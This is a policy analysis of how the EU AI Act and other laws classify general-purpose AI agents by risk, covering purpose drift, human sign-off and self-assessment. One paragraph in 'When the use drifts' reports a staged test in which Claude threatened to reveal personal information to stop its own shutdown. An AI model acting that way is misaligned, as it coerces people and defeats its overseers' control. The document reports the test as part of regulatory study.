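The shop might rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Companies that ruled out high-risk use are exempt from the duty to help, but this paragraph contains no such exception. The shop could argue that it is now the provider and the software company is its supplier. It would still need the software company to sign the agreement, even though that company had forbidden high-risk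 use.

In version two, if the agent was high-risk all along, its maker keeps the provider's duties and the shop is only a deployer. But the maker classifies its own product and has presumably recorded this one as not high-risk, so each side could hold the other responsible until an authority decides.

It is also unclear how much a customer has to do to change an agent's purpose. An employer who connects the agent to the applications inbox and writes standing instructions for ranking applicants has surely changed it. An office assistant who pastes in 40 CVs one afternoon is a harder case, although the harm to applicants is just as great. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

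### Several agents, one system

The shop could also split the work between three linked agents. One turns CVs into a table, a second summarises each candidate, and the office agent puts the summaries in order. The European Commission would judge the three as one high-risk system, as with the split hiring agent described earlier, because their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A fourth agent that books interview rooms would not be part of that system, because it is separable and its output doesn't affect who gets an interview.

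This rule makes statistical sense because errors add up along the chain. Suppose each of the three agents drops 5% of the qualified candidates who reach it, and their errors are independent. The chain keeps 0.95³, or about 86%, of qualified candidates and loses about one in seven. Someone who tested the agents separately would find a 5% error rate for each and might accept all three.

The Commission needs to revise the wording of paragraph 90. Paragraph 75 covers linked agents only if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 repeats this rule for systems that would otherwise qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, but it omits the condition when it mentions "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, it would deny the exemption to a program that only removes duplicate files, simply because the program works alongside an agent. It also cites paragraph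 72, which is about natural persons, when it apparently should cite paragraph 75.

A harder problem arises if nobody has described the chain's purpose. Each supplier can truthfully say that its own agent wasn't made for hiring. If the shop linked the agents, it is the obvious candidate for the provider's role. But a user might tell the office agent to "fill the vacancy", and that agent might call on the other two by itself. The combination then exists for a few minutes, and the user's request is the only statement of its purpose.

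### How often the class is unclear

The figure people are most likely to cite on this question comes from *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), published by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry. The study tried to classify 106 AI systems used in ordinary company departments, from marketing to legal. The descriptions came from a public library that appliedAI had built with funding from Germany's economics ministry. Each description gave the business problem, what the system did and how people used it.

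With several partner companies, appliedAI reduced the law to four questions: whether a system is an AI system, whether the Act applies to it, whether it is prohibited and, if not, whether it is high-risk. The Act was still under negotiation in March 2023, so the team worked from the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
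| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere between 18% and 58%. The number of unclear systems varied widely between departments. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk and one was unclear. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear.

The systems behind the 40% had known uses, and most of the doubts were about the wording of the law, so the figure doesn't show that general-purpose agents are impossible to classify. For example, appliedAI couldn't tell whether a bank acts "on behalf of" law enforcement when it looks for money laundering as the law requires. The Commission now answers that question in its draft, which treats an accounting firm doing the same thing as acting on its own behalf. Other cases were unclear because the description was too short. The appliedAI Institute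 for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* says the analysis also didn't consider the exemption for minor tasks, which was not yet law. Repeating the analysis under today's rules would probably leave fewer unclear cases.

Some of the doubts would remain, though, because they depend on the customer. For example, one system suggested routes to lorry drivers. Systems that allocate tasks to workers can be high-risk, and appliedAI thought this system's classification might depend on whether drivers would suffer for ignoring its suggestions. The software's maker can't know that in advance.

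The institute's 2026 study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, funded by Bavaria's digital ministry, applied the adopted Act to 628 German start-ups with a total of 2,451 uses of AI. A language model made a first classification from the firms' websites and product material, and lawyers and other reviewers checked the results. Each firm received the class of its riskiest use. The team couldn't classify 69 firms (11%), and about a quarter of the rest were high-risk.

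The earlier study counted systems and the later one counted firms, so the fall from 40% to 11% is not evidence of progress. One clearly high-risk product can be enough to classify a firm, even if its other products are doubtful. The 69 failures are still relevant to the Commission's approach, because sales material is part of the legal evidence of purpose and was not enough in these cases. A regulator would also have the technical documents, which might resolve some of them. Other cases depended on context. Software that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing, so the appliedAI Institute for Europe doubts that each use always has one intended purpose. It asked for guidance on multi-purpose and multi-agent systems, and the Commission's draft has since provided some.

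### When the use drifts

An agent's use can also change slowly. The shop's office agent starts sorting receipts in January. In March it begins answering candidates who ask about interview times. By May it files their CVs by date, and in June the manager asks it to put the promising ones on top. Going by the Commission's examples, filing documents in fixed categories can be a minor task, but labelling them as more or less useful is a judgement that affects the decision. The agent therefore moves into a listed use in June, although nobody has bought, installed or updated anything.

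A technical change can at least prompt a new assessment, but here only what the manager types has changed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its level of risk is fairly stable, and that the companies involved have well-defined roles. None of these holds for the shop's agent by June. The provider could perhaps see the change in its usage records but has little reason to look. A provider that knows hundreds of customers are ranking applicants will find it harder to maintain that it sincerely excludes that use.

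In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. A customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules. The same agent becomes high-risk if a company builds it into its credit decisions. They therefore want providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An inventory would record that the shop's agent can open the applications inbox, but it would have to be updated in June to show what the agent does there.

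Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its own behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Drift in how the agent is used is easier to trace because the requests can be logged, but someone still has to read the logs.

An agent can also depart from its purpose without any new request. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulation in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a company's email. The model learned of a plan to shut it down and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless the company dropped the plan. This was a staged test, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but nobody could have predicted the threat from a statement of the model's purpose.

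### Default, deployment or no purpose test

Supporters of classifying general-purpose agents as highest-risk by default can point out that only the provider can limit an agent for every customer at once. The provider also knows more about the model than its customers do. But the rule imposes the same duties for an agent that sorts receipts as for one that ranks people, and a provider can avoid it by rewriting its documents.

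Classifying an agent at deployment lets the person who knows the task make the decision. This fits the effects test, and Article 25 of the EU AI Act already takes this approach when customers change a system's purpose. But it relies on someone like a shop manager recognising that a casual request has legal consequences. It also gives the hardest duties to the smallest firms, and a provider that ruled out high-risk use does not have to help them.

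The same 2026 amendment offers a model for people who would stop classifying systems by purpose. The European Union's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent doesn't rely on purpose alone. It also prohibits selling a system if its design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent them. A company can't meet that test just by stating a different purpose in its marketing.

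The test would be harder to apply to hiring, because a ranked spreadsheet of applicants looks much like any other spreadsheet, whereas a sexual image is recognisable in itself. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an office agent's tasks is a listed use, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tasks, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so about 92% of the flags would be false. If the agent blocked every flagged task, customers would soon stop using it. It could instead ask a question such as "Will this affect who gets a job?", which would take them a few seconds to answer.

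That suggests a workable division. A provider that excludes hiring should have to build in some safeguard of this kind for the exclusion to count. The agent's class should depend on the task, and the duties should start when the customer confirms that the task is listed. The provider should then have to either block the task or give the customer the documents and access needed to do it lawfully. This would close the gap left by the exception in Article 25. A manager could still lie when asked, but could no longer claim ignorance.

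### Evidence that would settle it

Nobody has published figures on what share of customers use general-purpose agents for listed tasks. Treating every office agent as high-risk would be wasteful if the share is one in 10,000, but if it is one in ten, a contract clause excluding those tasks has little practical effect. If the true share is about 2%, a random sample of roughly 3,000 customers would measure it to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. Anthropic has already used a model to classify almost a million of its customers' tool calls, so providers could do this, although an independent body should choose the sample. Repeating the count with the same customers after six months would show how quickly their use changes.

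It would also help to test whether trained assessors agree, by having several of them classify the same hundred agents, first from the providers' documents alone and then with a description of how one customer uses each agent. Raw agreement would overstate their consistency, since two people who each label 60% of agents high-risk at random will still agree on about 52% of them. If agreement is well above chance from the documents alone, the Commission's approach can work before launch. If it rises sharply only once the assessors see the customer's use, each deployment should be classified separately. If it stays low even then, purpose is the wrong test for these agents.

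## Does a human who signs off lower the risk class?

People who agree on an agent's purpose can still disagree about who makes the decision. Suppose the hiring agent ranks 200 applicants, proposes eight for interview and waits for a recruiter to click "approve". The agent contributes little if the recruiter has already read all 200 applications, but if he clicks within ten seconds, the agent has in effect chosen the eight. Lawmakers who want a stricter class for influential agents have to decide how much influence puts an agent in that class, and their answers differ widely.

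### How much influence each law requires

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a recruiter's sign-off doesn't by itself take the hiring agent out of the high-risk category. High-risk status already requires human oversight. If meeting that requirement took a system out of the category, the requirement would lapse and the employer could remove the recruiter. The agent's influence on the hiring decision matters only at a second step, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

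Other laws make influence part of the definition. The table lists them roughly from the broadest wording to the narrowest, and its last two columns assume that each law applies to the employer.

| Law | Wording | Recruiter clicks at once | Recruiter reviews carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced | "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" | Covered | Covered |
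| US memo M-25-21 | "serves as a principal basis for" | Covered | Uncertain |
| California's privacy rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Covered | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably covered | Not covered |

In Colorado, a "substantial factor" only had to come from an AI system, help in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome, so a ranking qualified even if the recruiter read it critically. The "principal basis" test is harder to apply because recruiters can't easily say afterwards what mainly persuaded them. Under OMB's 2025 memo, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a sign-off doesn't determine its class there either.

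California's rules give the fullest definition of a real review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets all three conditions, the state's rules on automated decisions no longer apply to the agent.

Regulators and courts have read the word "solely" in the GDPR strictly. The data protection authorities' joint guidelines don't accept a token gesture as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

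### South Korea's two tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, explains the test in the government's draft guidelines. A high-impact system must operate in a listed area and be likely to significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. To judge the second condition, a company considers how important the right is and how much the system increases the risk.

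According to the law firm Cooley (2026), hiring is a listed sector, and an operator must check before deployment whether its system is high-impact. Cooley does not include human sign-off in either step, but lists human oversight among the requirements for high-impact systems. The guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, has a section on human supervision and a worked example for recruitment.

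An employer could still argue that a careful recruiter reduces the risk, because the context of use counts in the second step. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to decide. The ministry adopted revised guidelines on 29 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

Under Korea's privacy law, a person may refuse a decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation, but only if a "completely automated" system made it, according to a note by the Korean law firm Hwawoo, *개인정보위, 「자동화된결정에대한조치기준」 행정예고* (2024). An applicant can therefore lose these rights when a recruiter is involved, even though the agent stays in the high-impact class.

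### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case, C-634/21, shows why asking who signed last isn't enough. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a person known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The agency gave only a general explanation and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also reasoned that ruling the other way would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would fall outside Article 22, while the lender would be responsible for a calculation it couldn't explain.

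The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants to employers. If employers almost always interview the top-ranked applicants, the company may be deciding who gets an interview, even though a recruiter signs off.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and an approval rate would be a poor measure of it. A recruiter who accepts 98% of an agent's proposals may be careless, or the proposals may be good. A better test would have some recruiters choose without seeing the ranking. If they pick 60% of the agent's candidates, and recruiters who see the ranking pick 95%, seeing the ranking raises agreement by 35 percentage points.

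### The four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption

Under the AI Act, a system with a use listed as high-risk can leave that category if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples come from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Can pass | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
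| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks to find unusual ones | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the general legal rules on a benefit | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

The third condition allows a system the largest role. The system may flag that a caseworker refused a claim that colleagues usually grant, and the caseworker may then change the decision. But the caseworker must complete the original assessment before the system checks it, and a person must properly reconsider the case, including the original evidence.

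The European Commission is not entirely consistent about how the conditions for the exemption work. It says that meeting one condition is enough and that no separate risk assessment is made, but in the same paragraph it says the conditions should be read in light of the Act's general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome. If a tool performs a narrow task but still sways decisions, its provider could rely on the first statement and an authority could rely on the second. The second fits the Act better, because the exemption is meant for systems with only minor influence.

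### Profiling always defeats the exemption

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction. Nor is assessing the risk of a shipping container from its route and contents.

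The rule also protects people other than the applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, so it might meet the third condition. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. That is profiling, so the system loses the exemption.

The hiring agent meets none of the conditions. Ranking is more than a narrow procedure, and a proposal to interview eight named people is a specific recommendation, so it isn't preparatory. The second and third conditions require a person to have finished their work first, but this recruiter acts after the agent. Even if the agent met one condition, it would still be high-risk because it predicts from a CV how well somebody would do the job, which is profiling.

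A tool that does much less could avoid the high-risk class. Software that puts CVs into one format and removes duplicates performs a narrow procedure. Software that checks a recruiter's finished shortlist and points out that he skipped a required qualification might count as improving finished work, provided it doesn't assess the applicants or the recruiter. In both cases the recruiter still judges the applicants.

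### "Preparatory" tools that still sway decisions

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked people who make and use such systems how they would classify them. Its report, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The researchers chose systems that looked high-risk, but some interviewees thought the exemption covered theirs and others were unsure. In some cases, people discussing the same system classified it differently.

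The interviews took place before the Commission published its draft, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since. But FRA also found that none of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. Since the provider decides whether the exemption applies, a provider that has never examined the effect on rights may reach the wrong answer in good faith.

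One of FRA's examples is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory because an official makes the decision. But if the software mistakes the dialect, an official who doesn't speak the language has little chance of noticing. Under the Commission's draft, the tool probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because it evaluates an individual case.

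FRA wants authorities to read the exemption narrowly and collect evidence on how providers use it. If providers interpret a condition too broadly, the Commission can delete that condition.

### What reviewers do with biased advice

The largest experiment on professional reviewers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as job and loan applicants in 2023. The participants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to.

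In one experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

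The professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The warning evidently didn't prevent this, and participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one.

Yet they didn't follow either AI very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. Advice that changes a few choices in a hundred would hardly count as the "principal basis" of any single decision, but it can still change which group gets the jobs. Colorado's old test was whether the output could alter the outcome, so it would catch this influence.

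Participants also used their freedom to follow their own preferences, which had as much effect with an AI as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them described their role as representing their employer, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research service, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so it is better evidence of the direction of the influence than of its size in a real personnel department.

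Reviewers followed AI advice far more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates for interview, as HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or memberships indicated their race. Participants chose without AI in the first round, and in later rounds a simulated AI gave them neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or its advice was neutral. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

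*The Overreliance Trap*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, goes too far in concluding that recruiters copy an AI's racial bias almost perfectly. The study's 528 participants were members of the public recruited online, and because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants could follow the AI without passing over a better one. People might resist more if the AI rejected somebody who was clearly better. But many real shortlists include near-ties, and in those cases a biased ranking can decide the outcome unnoticed.

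### Where review did help

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from actual recruiting. Kaya and Bogers (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine or ignore the list, and could also search the database themselves. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

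The table shows women's chance of selection as a share of men's, measured across all available CVs, so 1 would mean equal rates.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking its top recommendations | 0.71 |
| Recruiter, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter, by searching after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| Recruiter, both methods together | 0.85 |
| Recruiter who ignored the list | 0.81 |

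The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies, so differences between jobs don't explain the improvement from 0.71 to 0.79. The last row covers the other 21,695. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job was, so the kinds of vacancy may partly explain the advantage of 0.85 over 0.81. Kaya and Bogers measured representation, not whether the recruiters picked the best people. Kaya works for Jobindex.

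The biased hiring agent from earlier gave interviews to 587 men and 413 women. With a ratio of women to men of 0.79, about 442 of the 1,000 interviews would go to women. If the recruiter also searched for candidates himself and the ratio reached 0.85, about 461 would. Reviewing the list alone would correct a third of the shortfall, and reviewing plus searching would correct a little over half.

Jobindex's recruiters took an active part in selection, looking at about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, opening 24 and contacting 23. The ratio also improved at each stage, from CVs seen to CVs opened to people contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention made the selection fairer. They also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, a pattern he called "falling asleep at the wheel".

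In a rougher comparison from Michigan's fraud-detection system, findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the system made alone, though staff may have handled easier cases.

### The case for a discount

Supporters of a lower class for agents with human review have a good argument about incentives. If an employer has the same duties whether or not a recruiter reads the applications, it saves money by cutting the recruiter's time to the legal minimum. A lower class would reward the employer for paying someone to review applications properly, as California's rules already do.

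They can also point to knowledge the software doesn't have. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, especially in ambiguous cases. A loan officer may know that a customer's income fell because of parental leave. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study likewise thought they were valuable because they could judge a candidate's particular situation.

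Reviewers can also make a good system worse. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, q the share of wrong proposals the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right proposals the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)w.

Review therefore reduces errors only if q/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the reviewer corrects 30 of them. If he also overturns 2% of the right ones, 19 in all, errors fall from 50 to 39. If he overturns 4%, they rise to 58. To reduce errors, he has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a right one when the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is wrong 1% of the time.

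In a 2024 review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Human sign-off is therefore most useful for an agent that makes many mistakes a person can recognise, but such an agent does not belong in a lower risk class.

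Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an opaque system takes the blame for its failure. They also cite Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty government algorithms look legitimate. Green wanted to move oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Lowering the risk class when a recruiter signs off would add to the problem, since the employer would have lighter duties while the recruiter took the responsibility.

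### What a reviewer would have to show

A lower risk class could still be reasonable if the employer had to prove that its review works. California's three conditions are a start, but they cover only the reviewer's knowledge, task and authority. A recruiter could formally meet all three and still approve everything the agent proposes.

The Jobindex results suggest that the reviewer should also look beyond the agent's list. Employers could require the recruiter to search for candidates himself, or to record his own choice for a sample of vacancies before he sees the ranking. Training may help a little. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, according to HRD.

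The employer could also test the review directly by mixing proposals with known errors into the recruiter's ordinary work. If he catches 90 of 100, his true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The test should also include correct proposals, to measure how many he overturns. Deliberate errors must not reach real applicants, so somebody has to remove any he approves. The employer would still have to compare the totals for men and women.

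Only the employer can produce this evidence, and only once the agent is in use. The provider has no basis for claiming a lower class in advance, because it sells the same "approve" button to every recruiter, no matter how much they read before clicking it. It would be better to keep the hiring agent's class unchanged and let an employer with good test results drop some duties, such as having a second person approve each proposal. The employer should have to resume those duties if it replaces the model or doubles the recruiter's workload, because the old results may no longer apply after either change.

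## Who should assign the class, and who checks it?

If an employer gets lighter duties for good test results, the regulator has to trust the employer's account of its own tests. Most AI laws already depend on this kind of trust, because the firm that sells or uses an agent decides which class it belongs in. In the EU, the provider classifies its system. In Colorado and California, a business works out for itself whether the rules cover its software, and a Canadian federal department answers the questionnaire about its own system. This makes sense because the firm knows what its agent does long before a regulator does. But the firm also pays for the duties attached to a high class, so it has a reason to choose a low one.

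### The EU's documented self-assessment

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", which gives a provider two ways to stay out of the high-risk category.

A provider may decide that its system has no listed use, and the Act doesn't require it to write that decision down or tell anyone. An office agent sold only for bookkeeping and correspondence would stay out of the high-risk class this way.

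Alternatively, the provider may accept that the system has a listed use but claim the Article 6(3) exemption for minor or preparatory work. According to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider must then document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. A firm selling a tool that only converts CVs into a single format would have to do this. A provider that wants to avoid attention therefore has more reason to deny the listed use than to claim the exemption.

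The register is less informative than the EU first planned. The original list, reproduced in *Annex II* by the civil liberties group Statewatch, includes a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the countries where it is available. The July 2026 amendment deleted both. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, an entry still gives the names of the provider and the system, the system's purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept it for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entries to reduce costs.

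The saving is probably small, because the provider still has to write the full assessment. The public loses more. A rejected applicant who looks up the CV tool will find that its provider considers it to perform a narrow procedural task, but not why. An authority can't tell from the entry whether the tool is on sale in its own country. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section, so the public can't see them.

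### The power to reclassify

The European Commission's *Article 80* requires an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption to evaluate the system's classification. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority must order the provider to comply by a deadline. Under this article, the provider faces a fine only if it misses that deadline or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules.

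Article 80 covers only systems whose providers claimed the exemption. If a provider said its system had no listed use, the authority has to rely on its general powers and has no register entry to start from.

Which authority is responsible also depends on who made the underlying model. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. If OpenAI builds an office agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. A start-up's agent built on another company's model would stay with a national authority. A national authority that suspects a problem with OpenAI's agent has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate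 this division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody knows how many providers will claim the exemption or how often authorities will object. New York City has had a comparable arrangement since 2023.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the phrase means that the employer relies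 on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law covers only one of them, depending on how each describes its own process. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that several companies had set their audits aside after the city's final rules clarified the point about weight, because they considered their staff involved enough.

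The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024). Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

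| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures don't show that 95% of employers are breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have audited the tool but withheld the result or posted it where the students didn't find it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices to applicants by email or post. The law gives outsiders no way to tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

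We don't know how many employers use a covered tool, so we can't calculate the compliance rate. The 14 audits would mean that 5% complied if all 267 employers with open jobs in the city used one, or half if only 28 did. This assumes that no employer published an audit without having to, but one in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

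Published audits have become more common. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 by early November 2024. But the published audits may not be typical. In the Cornell sample, only nine of 386 ratios comparing groups of applicants fell below 0.8, the usual American warning sign for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

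### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read complaint records and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

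The auditors also repeated the city's own check of 32 companies, all of which had already published an audit. The city had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how the companies had published the results. The comparison shows that the city missed faults in audits it had reviewed, but it doesn't cover companies that published none.

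The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to look for breaches no one had complained about. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

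The city may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making.

### Federal agencies label their own systems

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can at least see how many the agencies chose not to label as affecting rights or safety. In the combined inventory for 2024, agencies gave that label to about 350 of about 2,100 uses (one in six). The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 145 of its 227 uses (64%), and the Department of Homeland Security 39 of 158 (25%). A single "high-impact" label replaced the separate rights and safety categories in 2025, so later counts aren't directly comparable.

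The two departments could both be right despite the gap between them, because veterans' hospitals use AI in diagnosis and treatment, where an error can injure someone. A fairer test would compare how several agencies label the same product when they use it for the same task.

A label also didn't guarantee that the safeguards were in place. OMB gave agencies up to an extra year to apply them to about 200 of the labelled uses. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but has to explain in writing why the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

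Inventories have the same weakness as New York's hiring law, because they contain only what agencies report. In August, City & State (2026) covered a state audit that highlighted that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that reporting has improved or that agencies have more tools.

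### When it pays to choose a lower class

Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that an authority detects the wrong class, and F the fine. A firm that cares only about money gains by under-classifying when

C > p × F.

Suppose a European firm with 50 employees and a turnover of €10 million sells one hiring agent. We set C at €216,000, the low end of the official first-year range for a firm of this size. Article 99 of the AI Act caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher cap applies to large companies and the lower one to small firms, so this firm risks a fine of at most €300,000.

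| Firm | C | Maximum F | Under-classifying pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 employees, starting from nothing | €216,000 | €300,000 | 72% |
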